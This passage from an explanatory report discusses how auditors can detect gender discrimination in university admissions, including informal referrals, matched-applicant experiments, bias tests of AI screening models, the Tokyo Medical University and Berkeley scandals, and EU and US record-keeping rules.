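3. The man has better scores, and the researchers assume that men with his scores typically have unrecorded qualities at least as good as those of women with her scores. Tutors should therefore expect more of him.
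4. The men's bar must then be higher than the women's.

The actual test used a somewhat stronger version of the assumption, which also covers pairs whose chances are both above or both below 50%.

Men and women received offers at about the same rate, both overall and after adjusting for scores. But some men had a lower estimated chance of an offer than women whose school exam, aptitude and interview scores were all at least a tenth of a standard deviation lower. The researchers found no significant evidence of the reverse. They concluded that men faced a higher bar than women among both state and private school applicants.

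The argument depends on the assumption in the third step, that applicants with clearly better scores also tend to be at least as good in ways the data omit. To check it, Bhattacharya and colleagues treated the interview score as if it were missing. Whichever sexes they compared, they found that applicants who did better on the other measures also had higher predicted interview scores. This gives the assumption some support, but the same pattern may not hold for teachers' letters. If teachers wrote much stronger letters for women with lower scores, tutors could have held everyone to the same standard. The men later did better than the women in university exams, which makes this explanation less likely.

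Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that the tutors may have wanted to help women, or felt pressure to equalise success rates. Tutors who ignored gender altogether could also have produced the result, so they may not have intended to treat men and women differently.

At the simulated university with referrals, the same test would indicate a higher bar for women. In the easier department, a man with an average test score has a 75% chance of admission. A woman who scores 0.1 standard deviations higher has only a 65% chance, and a woman would need to score about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the man to match his chance. So the test would detect the referral effect without data on referrals. Its conclusion that women face a higher bar is correct if referrals reflect only personal connections. If referrals reflect ability, women with slightly higher scores are more likely to lack a relevant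 quality, and the test's assumption fails.

Finding no such pair would not rule out discrimination at a university. In a simulation based on the real data, the method detected medium-sized differences between the bars but missed very small ones.

### Applications that differ only in gender

Experimenters can avoid unrecorded differences by inventing the applicants. In a *matched-applicant experiment*, they send out applications that are the same in every relevant respect except the trait under study. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, by Isley, Gaebler and Goel, describes a well-known early example by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. Employers called back applicants with names such as Emily or Greg significantly more often than applicants with otherwise identical applications and names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

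*The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, uses data from one such experiment, in which researchers studying age discrimination sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones, though the two groups had comparable skills and experience.

An experiment like this measures the committee's own response to gender, α. It would miss the referral, because no professor phones the committee about an invented applicant. If a referral has already raised a rating in the file, changing the name does not change that rating.

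An auditor can still use the experiment to distinguish two universities whose records are identical. At one, men receive more referrals but the committee ignores gender, so it would treat both versions of an application alike. At the other, the committee rolls a die with better odds for men, so the male version would do better. If real records show a gap and a good experiment does not, the auditor has reason to look for another source of advantage for men, which could be referrals or some other difference between male and female applicants that the records omit.

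### Emails to professors before anyone applies

Researchers must vary gender before the application to test the informal step itself. Katherine Milkman, Modupe Akinola and Dolly Chugh did this in *What Happens Before?* (2015). They emailed more than 6,500 professors in 89 disciplines at 259 US universities, posing as students who wanted to discuss research opportunities before applying for a doctorate. They randomly assigned each student a name that suggested a man or a woman who was white, Black, Hispanic, Indian or Chinese. The messages otherwise differed only in whether the student asked to meet that day or a week later.

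When students asked for a meeting a week away, professors responded to white men at a higher rate than to all the other students as a group. The difference was larger in better-paid disciplines and at private universities. Having more women and minorities among the professors was not associated with less discrimination.

The main comparison does not isolate bias against women, because the other students include men from ethnic minorities. A reply to an email is also much less than a referral, but a student who gets no reply loses a chance to form the kind of relationship that leads to one. Neither admissions records nor an experiment with completed applications would show this loss.

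### Whether letters favour men

Spoken referrals are hard to study because they leave no text, so most of the direct evidence concerns recommendation letters, and it is mixed.

Toni Schmader and colleagues (2007) compared 886 recommendation letters for applicants to chemistry and biochemistry posts at a US university. The letters for men and women were more alike than different, but those for men contained more words of exceptional praise, such as "outstanding". Kuheli Dutt and colleagues (2016) examined 1,224 letters for postdoctoral fellowships in the geosciences and found that women were about half as likely as men to receive an excellent letter rather than a good one.

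Robert Bernstein and colleagues (2022) found much less in a more recent study of 2,206 letters for academic jobs in particle physics and the social sciences. Standard counts of different types of words showed few gender differences. A broader search for gendered language found differences that favoured men in physics and women in the social sciences, but letters described female physicists as "brilliant" far more often than male ones.

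All three studies cover people who were applying for academic jobs or fellowships and had already found someone to write them a recommendation, so the data leave out students whose professors declined. Weaker letters for women could also reflect a real difference between the candidates in a particular sample. An auditor therefore can't assume that men at a given university receive more or better recommendations.

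### Testing AI systems that screen applicants

At the two-department university, changing the gender input revealed the referral advantage that the model had learned from past decisions. A similar test works for models that read application text and have no gender column.

Isley and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by random amounts averaging *b* points. This artificial advantage resembles an unreported referral because it depends on gender and appears nowhere in the application.

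They then trained models to predict the altered scores from the text of the applications, without giving them a gender column. To test the models, they used AI to rewrite each application in a male and a female version, changing the name, pronouns, titles, family terms and gendered jobs and organisations. On average, the male version's lead was close to

−0.67 + 2*b* × 0.912

The term 2*b* is the artificial gap between men and women. The factor 0.912 measures how much the rewriting changes the applicant's apparent gender, where 1 would be a complete change. The −0.67 is the female version's lead before the researchers added any advantage. With *b* = 1, the male version leads by about 1.2 points. With *b* = 2.5, almost no women remain among the top 20% of applicants.

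The models had learned the hidden advantage as a response to gendered language. The test can still miss a small advantage. By the formula, *b* = 0.37 would exactly offset the female version's lead, so the auditor would find no difference.

As a remedy, Isley and colleagues propose replacing the raw text with AI-generated ratings on hundreds of criteria chosen by experts. They report that this reduced group disparities and improved the quality of the admitted class. Some of the criteria draw on recommendation letters, so bias in the letters could still affect the result.

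Universities might instead check a model against past decisions, but those decisions may contain the same bias. Sariola and colleagues trained models on the age-discrimination data after equalising callback rates between age groups. The models appeared fair when compared with the employers' decisions, but showed a disparity of about 10 percentage points once the researchers had corrected decisions that probably depended on age. The researchers knew how many decisions to correct because the experiment had given both age groups comparable résumés, which a university can't assume of its real applicants.

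*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) generated 60,800 résumés from US population statistics rather than adding a new gender or race to existing résumés, which can break realistic links between that trait and a person's career. Eight AI models scored the résumés. The paper then separated effects that run through education and experience from effects that run through names and addresses, and found patterns of discrimination that overall comparisons missed. Neither the résumés nor the method covers anything a referee might say to an employer.

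### Altered scores at Tokyo Medical University

Internal documents can show exactly how an advantage arose. In 2018, prosecutors charged an official at Japan's education ministry, MEXT, with accepting favours from Tokyo Medical University. Three lawyers then investigated the university's admissions, using interviews, electronic data and other documents. MEXT (2018), in *Results of the Emergency Survey on Fairness in Medical School Admissions*, summarised how the university had altered that year's essay marks:

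1. It multiplied everyone's mark, out of 100, by 0.8.
2. It added 20 points for men who were still at school or had left up to two years earlier.
3. It added 10 points for men who had spent three years resitting the exam.
4. It added nothing for women, or for men who had spent four years resitting.

A male school-leaver with 50 marks therefore ended up with 60 points, the same as a woman with 75 marks.

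The university had altered scores by gender and age since the 2006 exam, according to JUAA's *Supplementary Review for Tokyo Medical University* (2021), a report by a Japanese accreditation body. Its overall pass rates often gave no hint of this:

| Year | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| 2014 | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| 2015 | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 2016 | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 2017 | 5.3% | 5.7% |
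| 2018 | 9.0% | 2.9% |

Women had the higher pass rate in three of the six years, so pass rates alone did not expose the practice. Asking markers to grade identical essays under different names would not have exposed it either, because the university changed the marks afterwards. An auditor needed the original marks or the formula used to change them.

MEXT also surveyed Japan's other medical schools. In 2018, men had the higher pass rate at 57 of 81 schools. At first, none of the schools reported giving particular applicants extra points. In December, the ministry reported improper practices at ten schools and discrimination against women at four, according to Rappler, a news site. So for most of the schools where men did better, the ministry did not find discrimination against women.

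Personal connections also affected scores in Tokyo. The university gave the official's son 10 extra points on the 400-point first-stage exam and gave five other applicants between 10 and 49. The lawyers listed pressure from the alumni association among the causes of the misconduct. MEXT did not say in its summary whether these individual favours went mostly to men.

The evidence also helped individual women. Jiji Press (2022) reported in *Tokyo Medical Univ. Ordered to Pay 18 M. Yen over Exam-Rigging* that a court awarded damages to 27 former applicants. Four received more because they would or might have passed without the changes. Admission rates alone could not have identified these four.

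JUAA approved the university in 2017 but withdrew its approval after the scandal. The university has since introduced access logs and regular checks of pass rates by gender. According to MEXT (2024), the pass rates for men and women were 15.2% and 12.9% in 2022, 7.8% and 8.6% in 2023, and 8.8% and 7.3% in 2024. Chance could explain each year's difference. But the pass rates for 2013, 2015 and 2017 also looked harmless, so the logs and original marks are better evidence that the practice has stopped.

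### Personal connections at the University of California

The California State Auditor's *The University of California* (2020) identified 64 applicants whom four campuses had improperly admitted over six academic years because of donations or personal connections. These cases are closer to the informal referral. The finding did not concern gender discrimination, but it shows how an investigator can trace influence that the application files do not record.

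Coaches had presented 22 of the 64 applicants, who lacked the necessary ability, as athletic recruits. The other 42 got into Berkeley through its regular admissions process, most after someone connected to the university had brought them to the admissions office's attention. Berkeley's fundraising office sent the admissions office the names of applicants with links to donors. One year it marked some of them as priorities, and Berkeley admitted all of those it had marked. The former admissions director also invited staff to send her the names of relatives and friends who had applied, so that she could review their applications personally.

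The auditor combined the university's data with staff emails. Two readers rated each Berkeley application, and 13 of the 42 applicants had the lowest possible ratings, which would normally have made rejection almost certain. But the auditor could not identify the favours from ratings alone, because in 2019–20 Berkeley's College of Letters and Science admitted about 1,600 applicants with a rating of "Recommend" or lower while rejecting about 600 with better ratings. The campus had no written criteria that could explain these choices. The emails and lists of names showed which applicants had connections.

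For the athletes, the California State Auditor began with records of who had played. According to its account of the methods, it searched donation records and emails for recruits who had left their team within a year and lacked sufficient athletic talent. It counted an athlete's admission as improper only when it had definitive evidence, such as an email.

A statistical audit could not have found the 42 Berkeley cases. They came from three admissions cycles, about 14 a year, and Berkeley received 87,000 freshman applications in 2019–20. If half of those applicants were men and all 14 favours went to men, men's admission rate would rise by about 0.03 percentage points. Favours on this scale matter to the people who lose a place, but they could not produce a gap like the 11.5 points at the simulated university.

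The true number of improper admissions is probably higher. The auditor reviewed only some of the sports teams and could not find one of the fundraising office's lists among the emails. An auditor would find even less evidence of a referral made entirely in conversation, unless a participant was willing to describe it.

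## What institutions have to record and what an audit may claim

The California State Auditor could trace favours at Berkeley only because staff had put them in writing. A university could routinely collect such evidence by keeping a *referral log*, in which staff record every attempt to influence an admission decision outside the application form.

### What a referral log would contain

| Entry | Use to an auditor |
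|---|---|
| Who made contact, and how they know the applicant | Shows whether some professors or alumni recommend mostly men |
| Which applicant they recommended | Links the referral to gender, department and test score |
| Who received the message, and when | Shows whether the referral came before the ratings |
| Rating or provisional decision before and after | Shows what the referral changed |

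The last entry is the most valuable. Suppose the first department at the two-department university makes a provisional decision on every applicant before it hears from any referrer. Of every 100 applicants with a referral, it provisionally admits 50 and admits 80 in the end, so referrals raise the admission rate for this group by 30 percentage points. This figure, together with the log's count of referrals for men and women, accounts for men's 6-point lead.

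If an auditor compares applicants with and without referrals, the difference may arise because professors recommend better students. The before-and-after comparison uses two decisions about the same applicants, so their ability cannot explain the change. It fails if a committee member had already heard about the applicant informally, because the referral then influences both decisions.

Even a complete log would not show whether the referrals were deserved, or whether an auditor should hold them fixed.

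### Privacy and unlogged conversations

A log contains personal data about applicants and about people who thought they were speaking in confidence. Some professors would say less if they knew that an applicant might one day read their remarks. The university can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately, but an audit still requires someone who can link each entry to an application.

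Influence may also move to channels that nobody logs. Suppose half of the referrals in the first department go unlogged, for men and women alike. The log then lists 20% of the men and 10% of the women. Among applicants without an entry, a quarter of the men and a ninth of the women still have a referral, so the department admits 57.5% of these men and 53.3% of these women. An auditor who treated the log as complete would mistake the 4.2-point difference for the committee's own preference.

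If only men's referrals go missing, the log lists 20% of each sex and looks fair, but the gap between men and women without an entry grows to 7.5 points. A partial log can therefore make a committee that ignores gender look prejudiced, which gives honest members a reason to fill it in completely. A university could also accept recommendations only through a written form open to every applicant's referees, and treat any other contact as a breach of the rules.

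### The EU's rules for admissions systems

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes AI systems that determine admission to educational institutions as high-risk. The Act covers a model that scores applicants, but not a committee that reads their files without one. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

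Article 10 of the Act requires developers to use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. They must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and identify gaps that would prevent them from complying with the Act. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it runs. Developers and the institutions that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

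A developer who examined the simulated university's records would find the 11.5-point gap but not its cause. A developer who knew about the referrals could report their absence as a gap in the data. But these articles do not require anyone to record a referral made by phone, so it would appear in the system's log only if the system received it as an input.

The Act also requires human oversight, so staff will sometimes overrule the system. If a professor phones and a committee member then admits an applicant with a low score, an auditor can spot the exception by comparing the logged score with the final decision, but would still have to ask why it happened. Six months is a short time to keep logs for this purpose, because the scores may be gone if an audit begins a year after the decisions.

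### The US collection of admissions data

In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Education to collect more admissions data. The result was the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), a survey of four-year colleges. According to a Federal Register notice, the survey's purpose was to find signs of racial preferences, but the data also cover sex.

NCES's *Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS) Package* (2025), the instructions from the department's statistics centre, requires colleges to enter each applicant's race, sex, year, admission status, family income and test scores, plus school grades for undergraduates. It has no field for referrals, recommendation letters or contact with the admissions office, so a referral would not appear in the ACTS data.

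The gap it causes might not appear either. The undergraduate lists leave out the department someone applied to. This does not matter at colleges that admit students to the institution as a whole, but if the two-department university reported its undergraduate applicants, the totals would show equal admission rates and hide men's lead in each department. The graduate totals are split into ten fields of study, but one combines engineering, biology, mathematics, computing and the physical sciences, so differences between those departments can still hide a gap or create one.

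Under the instructions, institutions report early and regular admission only for students who got in. Men and women may apply early at different rates, but nobody can calculate the admission rate for early applicants without knowing how many there were.

The Department of Education does not receive the individual records. Colleges upload them to a tool that calculates totals, and the contractor deletes them when the collection ends, according to RTI International's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). This protects applicants' privacy, but it means an auditor who later wants to link a referral to an application must get both records from the college.

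The opinion article *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges* (Garcia, 2026) objects that such data also omit what happened before students applied. It cites a study in which school counsellors who judged transcripts showing equal preparation were less likely to recommend Black girls for advanced calculus. Such a recommendation could affect an applicant's grades and choice of college without being recorded in ACTS.

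The first round of the ACTS data collection, which asked for seven years of data, also gives an idea of how much work record-keeping takes. *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome* (Alonso, 2026) describes a survey of 596 institutions, of which only 17% had all the undergraduate data. About two thirds needed at least 200 hours for the work, and 87% said that unclear definitions made it harder. Some had not kept data on applicants who never enrolled, which an admissions audit needs. A referral log would need fewer entries, but "contact with the committee" is harder to define than a test score. Starting a log now would be much easier than reconstructing one later.

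In April 2026, a federal judge barred the department from enforcing the survey's deadlines against public institutions in 17 states, and later that month he extended the protection to 178 more colleges. Bloomberg Law's *More Colleges Excused From Federal Admissions Diversity Survey* (2026) reports that he objected to the "rushed and chaotic manner" in which the survey was introduced. The orders do not apply nationwide, and as of July other colleges generally still had to report, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts and Other States Sued the U.S. Department of Education* (2026). By then the department had asked the court to let it supply a better justification without cancelling the survey.

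In a separate case, a judge dismissed the Justice Department's lawsuit to obtain Harvard's admissions records on 2 November 2026 because the government had skipped required steps, but he allowed it to sue again. He did not decide whether federal agencies may demand data on individual applicants, according to Rahman (2026), in *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*.

### Causal Cards

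Even with better records, an audit's findings would still depend on assumptions, which are easily lost in a summary. "We found no path from gender to admission in this graph" soon becomes "gender does not affect admission". To prevent this, *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) proposes *Causal Cards*, short forms that accompany a finding when analysts pass it to the people who will act on it.

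They show the need for such a form with census data on income, from which they omitted nothing between trials. They gave the same columns to three standard programs that infer causal graphs from data:

- PC, which tests which variables are independent of each other, drew a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths.
- GES, which searches for the graph with the best statistical score, kept a direct path from sex but found none from race.
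- FCI, which works like PC but allows for hidden common causes, left the influence of sex, race and age unresolved. Its only fully directed path led from marital status to income.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because FCI makes weaker assumptions and so can draw fewer conclusions. Zanna and colleagues do not treat the three graphs as equally credible. In admissions, the order of events also determines the direction of some arrows without a program. But none of these programs could identify the referral as the cause of a gap if the data have no column for it.

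A Causal Card has six parts. For the simulated university with unrecorded referrals, an auditor might fill it in like this:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Admission to two departments. Claim: the committee prefers men. |
| Causal graph | Gender may affect admission directly and through department choice. Test scores affect admission. |
| Assumptions and omissions | No hidden factor affects both department choice and admission. The records omit informal referrals. |
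| Stability | Men lead by 11.5 points at equal scores and departments. Unequal referrals could explain the whole lead. |
| Status of the claim | Unresolved |
| Response | Ask for emails, interview staff and start a referral log. |

Each claim in an audit has its own status. On the same evidence, the claim that admission rates differed between matched men and women could be *stable* while a claim about the committee's preference remains *unresolved*. Zanna and colleagues use a third label, *assumption-sensitive*, for claims that change when the analyst changes a reasonable assumption.

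They have not tested whether the cards help anyone make better decisions, and they offer no general rule for which alternative graphs an auditor must consider. They also recognise that institutions may exaggerate uncertainty to delay a remedy, which is why the last part of the card matters. A university that cannot explain an 11.5-point gap can still stop taking phone calls about applicants while the auditor investigates.

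### Committing to a graph in advance

A university could also choose its causal graph after seeing the results. If men and women differ only in their ratings, it can declare the ratings a fair reason for admission. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* proposes that institutions publish a graph before they use a model and mark each path as acceptable or not. The model then issues with every decision a signed record containing a digital fingerprint of the graph, so that nobody can quietly replace the graph.

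The auditor calculates a *Causal Harm Rate*, the share of people whose result would change if their gender changed only along the unacceptable paths. In the paper's tests, a rate above 5% counts as a violation.

One objection is that an institution can commit to a graph that hides discrimination. In the paper's experiment on simulated lending data with direct discrimination, the model approved 45% of men and 16% of women. The harm rate was 43% with the correct graph, but only 1.2%, well within the limit, when the researchers left out the arrow from gender to the decision.

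Marking a path as acceptable has a similar effect. In another simulation, gender affected credit scores and debt, and both paths were marked as acceptable. The harm rate was zero, although the model approved 32% of men and 26% of women. The two experts who helped draw the graph also agreed less often about which arrows were acceptable than about which existed.

Adding an arrow that did not belong in the graph only raised the harm rate from 43% to 44.5%. A regulator could therefore require every graph to include an arrow from gender to the decision, and leave it to the institution to show that its effect is small. Outsiders should be able to challenge the labels before the first decision. The auditor should also report the ordinary gaps, which do not depend on the graph.

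Advance commitment still has some value with these safeguards, because a university that had marked referrals as unacceptable could not reclassify them as acceptable after an auditor found that men received more of them. But the signed record covers only the model's inputs and outputs, so it would certify the model's decision and omit the phone call that led a committee member to overrule it.

### Wording the result

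Auditors can keep a finding from growing in the retelling by putting its conditions in the same paragraph. For the simulated university with referrals, an auditor with a thousand applicants could describe **a gap of unknown origin** like this:

Among applicants with the same department and test score, the university admitted men more often than women, by 11.5 percentage points on average, give or take 7. The records do not show why. The committee may have preferred men, or men may have had an advantage that the records omit, such as informal referrals, and either could be discriminatory.

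At the university where referrals act through the officers' rating, men and women with the same rating have equal chances. With 4,000 applicants, half of them women, the auditor could report **no gap given stated adjustments**:

Among applicants with the same rating, the admission rates of men and women differed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Comparing applicants this way means assuming that the rating is a fair reason for admission. Men received high ratings more often than women (60% versus 50%), and the university admitted 46% of men and 40% of women overall. The auditors did not establish whether the ratings were fair.

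An **undecidable** result needs a reason, and a statement of what evidence would help. The auditor should also say whether the test could have come out differently, since no admission decisions could have changed the verdict for Berkeley's six departments. For the university whose mathematics and literature departments both favoured men while admitting equal shares of each sex, the report could read:

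Each department admitted 60% of its male and 60% of its female applicants. These rates do not show whether the departments treated men and women alike, because applicants' academic strengths may have influenced both where they applied and whether they got in. The records are consistent with equal treatment, a preference for men, or a preference for women, and no test of these records alone could have shown which was true. School marks in mathematics and literature would help settle the question, and the auditors have asked the university for them.
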